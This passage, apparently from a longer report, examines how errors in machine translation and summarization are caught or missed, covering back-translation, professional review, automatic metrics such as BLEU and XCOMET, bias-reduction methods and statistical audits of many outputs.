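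Back-translation did worse on the good translations, perhaps because translating back adds errors. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives the example "Select this link to look at our home page". The Italian version was acceptable, but it came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Systems have improved a great deal since, but a doctor who sees a clumsy back-translation still can't tell whether the problem arose in the original translation or in the translation back.

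Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, ran a similar test with 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Participants judged whether each of 20 translated sentences about COVID-19 was safe to share with a neighbor, first alone and then with one of four aids. Half the translations were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Aid | Correct decisions | Correct decisions changed to wrong ones |
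|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation by a Llama model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

For the last aid, software writes questions about the English text, answers them from both the original and the back-translation, and shows the two sets of answers side by side. Even with this help, people got nearly one decision in four wrong. They were also generally better at recognizing good translations than bad ones, although missing a bad translation is the more dangerous mistake. Ki and colleagues chose sentences on which bilingual annotators largely agreed, so real cases may be harder.

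### How back-translation restores the right word

A back-translation can also look perfect when the translation is wrong. Somers's example is "tit for tat", which one system turned word for word into meaningless Portuguese and then back into "tit for tat".

Current systems can hide an error in another way, because they weigh the text in front of them against what people usually write. Suppose that English machine manuals say oil "must" be collected 99 times for every time they say it "should" be. Suppose also that a foreign word for "should" makes "should" 20 times as likely, relative to "must", as it was before. The odds are then

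99 × 1/20 ≈ 5 to 1 in favor of "must"

and a system that always takes the likelier word writes "must". The English reviewer sees the sentence they expected, while the foreign reader has a recommendation in place of a duty.

Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested whether translating farm machinery manuals back into English exposes errors. A small European model, EuroLLM, back-translated 5,332 passages in 24 languages, each with one planted error. In one passage, the Estonian said that used oil "should" be collected, but after training on the manufacturer's other manuals, the model translated this as "must", which hid the error. The training reduced the share of weakened duties still visible in the English from 94% to 30%. It also raised the model's COMET score from 80.0 to 84.9, so a company that chose its back-translator by that score would have picked the version that hid more errors.

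The untrained model restored the original duty in only 3% of cases, which suggests that a general-purpose system is safer for this job than one trained on the documents. It still isn't fully reliable. In *AskQE* (2025), GPT-4 judged that 10% to 13% of planted critical errors, depending on the type, were no longer identifiable after back-translation.

### Review by professional translators

A bilingual reviewer avoids these problems but may still overlook errors in a fluent draft. In Brewster and colleagues' study of children's discharge sheets, professionals took up to three times as long to correct ChatGPT-4o's drafts in some languages as in others. The texts averaged 75 words.

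| Language | Minutes to correct a draft | Minutes to translate from scratch | Overall quality of corrected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | Higher than professional |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | Higher |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | Higher |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | Similar |
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | Similar |

The corrected drafts beat the professionals' own translations in the three languages where reviewers took longest. Six languages are too few to establish a pattern, and Bengali and Chinese are nearly tied on time. But one would expect this result if some reviewers were skimming, and Brewster and colleagues mention overreliance on the machine's output as a risk.

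The study collected quality ratings and did not report how many of the draft's errors the reviewers missed. A hospital could measure this by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers miss. Briva-Iglesias nevertheless concludes that the evidence on written healthcare translation increasingly favors expert correction of machine drafts over uncorrected output or fully manual translation.

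When reviewers can't check every text, software can choose which ones they see. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tried this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Software translated each one back into Pali and compared the result with the original. Reviewing the fifth that looked most suspicious would have caught 139 of about 207 major errors, or 67%. The researchers had filled the sample with risky passages, so the percentage could differ in ordinary work.

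### What automatic checks compare

Overlap measures such as BLEU can score a dangerous translation higher than a safe one. Suppose the reference is "Do not take this medicine with milk". The dangerous translation "Do take this medicine with milk" scores 100% on single-word overlap, because all six of its words appear in the reference. The correct translation "Never take this drug with milk" scores 67%, because only four of its six words do.

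Learned quality scores, such as COMET and the quality estimates the doctors saw, come from neural networks trained to predict human ratings. These networks can treat "drug" and "medicine" as equivalent here, but their scores reflect what raters noticed in the training texts.

Entailment tests automate the strict check of a summary, which accepts a claim only if the source implies it. A good test rejects a claim that is too broad, but it can pass one that is weaker than the source. If a tenant *must* leave by Friday, it follows that she *may* leave by Friday, so a summary could turn a duty into an option and still pass. Testing whether the summary also implies the source would catch this change, but it would reject every summary that omits anything.

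### Negation, duties, numbers and tone

Oksanen also trained EuroLLM to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. The table shows the share of planted errors that this direct checker and back-translation each exposed.

| Planted error | Back-translation, untrained model | Back-translation, trained model | Direct checker, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% | 85% |
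| Changed unit | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| Opposite word, such as "on" for "off" | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Weakened duty | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Removed negation | 85% | 66% | 98% |

Training hurt back-translation and helped the checker, probably because a back-translator learns to produce the usual English while a checker learns to report differences. The checker was good mainly at the kinds of error included in its training. Numbers divided by ten were not included, and it caught only 4% to 55% of them, depending on the training run. A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught every such error but also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator.

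Real translations were a harder test. The checker flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, but only one of the 20 had a real difference from the English. Ten of the false alarms came from *tulee*, a normal way to express a duty in Finnish, which the checker read as "should". A reviewer who sees 19 false alarms for every real one may soon stop reading the flagged passages carefully.

EuroLLM has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a large current model might do much better. But Clef, a much larger model that Oksanen used as a judge, still treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as having the same meaning.

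Software can also react to changes in wording that don't alter the facts. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, rewrote summaries in seven ways that should keep the facts and rescored them with six automatic checks. All six scored at least some of the rewrites differently from the originals. Equivalent negations, such as "not illegal" for "legal", caused particular trouble. One check, UniEval, performed poorly on them in science fiction, legal judgments and computer science. Even MiniCheck, whose scores otherwise changed very little, performed poorly on them in legal texts.

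*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that every measure scored a real translation higher than one with its words shuffled, but it also found gaps in detecting wrong tenses, wrong titles and old words translated in their modern senses. Missing tense errors would matter for science summaries, where models often restate a past result as a general truth in the present tense.

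Errors in tone and slang are even harder to catch. For *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), Qiu, Wu and colleagues collected 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts. One post asks how many "meters" something cost, where "meters" is slang for money. The literal translation is nonsense, yet it scored 0.880 on XCOMET, a metric related to COMET. On average, translations with severe errors scored higher (0.743) than those without errors (0.568), probably because the worst errors were literal translations, which stay close to the source's words.

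XCOMET scored nearly three in five of the bad translations above 0.7. These made up 29% of the sample, which was designed to be about half bad. Language models were better judges, but still not good ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.5 reached 0.338 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.438. Short notes explaining the slang raised a small Qwen model's exact agreement from 32% to 44%, which suggests it mainly lacked knowledge of the slang. The posts were full of slang, so the scores are probably more useful on plain prose.

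### Fixes and their side effects

Preventing a shift would be better than catching it, but instructions alone have had mixed results. Asking for accuracy made most models' science summaries broader. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods of reducing bias, and none reduced every kind. The table gives the share of Llama 3 8B's product-review summaries that changed the review's sentiment or favored its opening.

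| Method | Sentiment changed | Opening favored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Making negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Adjusting randomness while writing | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Summarizing each third separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Asking the model to be unbiased | 15.2% | 22.9% |

The method in the second row changes the decoding by adding the logarithm of a weight to the scores of chosen words, so a weight of one half would halve a word's odds against any other. With this method, nine fewer summaries in 1,000 changed the sentiment, which could be chance, and the share that favored the opening more than doubled. The method's basic flaw is that it suppresses the reviewer's real complaints as well as invented ones.

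Summarizing each third separately should have weighted the parts equally, so the higher figure in its last column is odd. It may reflect a flaw in the measure as much as in the summaries.

Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, took the opposite approach and tried to keep morally loaded words in summaries. They assumed that journalists choose or quote these words on purpose. In automatic tests and in ratings by crowd workers and experts, their method preserved the moral framing better than existing approaches without lowering overall quality. The method helps keep a word like "scandal" when the journalist used it, but it would not by itself stop a model from adding the word to a summary of a neutral article.

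A better judge can also improve the translator. Qiu and colleagues trained a small model to recognize cultural errors and used its judgments as the reward when training a translation model. The share of poor translations fell from 25.6% to 4.9%, a far larger effect than any in the table above, but the method required people to rate over 13,000 translations.

### Checking one text and auditing many

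A pharmacist who compares one Spanish sheet with its original can find a wrong dose but not a small lean in one direction, because a single change could have gone either way by chance. Finding a lean requires an audit that counts the direction of changes across many outputs.

The interview summaries by GPT-3.5 that Alessa and colleagues examined are an example. Of 1,000 summaries, 142 came out more positive than the interview and 106 more negative. McNemar's test, which Shafiabadi and Yvon used for translations, gives

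(142 − 106)² ÷ (142 + 106) ≈ 5.2

Chance alone would produce a value that high only about one time in 40, so there is probably a positive lean, though errors in the sentiment labels could contribute to it.

Audits need a lot of text. An auditor needs about 200 changed texts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split in the direction of the changes. If one text in 20 changes, the auditor needs 4,000 outputs with their sources, which a large hospital has but a patient doesn't. Outsiders can sometimes generate their own outputs, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did when they rebuilt Grok's feature from its published instructions.

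A set of texts can pass an audit even when individual texts have shifted, because opposite changes cancel out in the test. GPT-3.5's summaries of product reviews pass, although 160 of 1,000 were labeled differently from the review, 79 as more positive and 81 as more negative.
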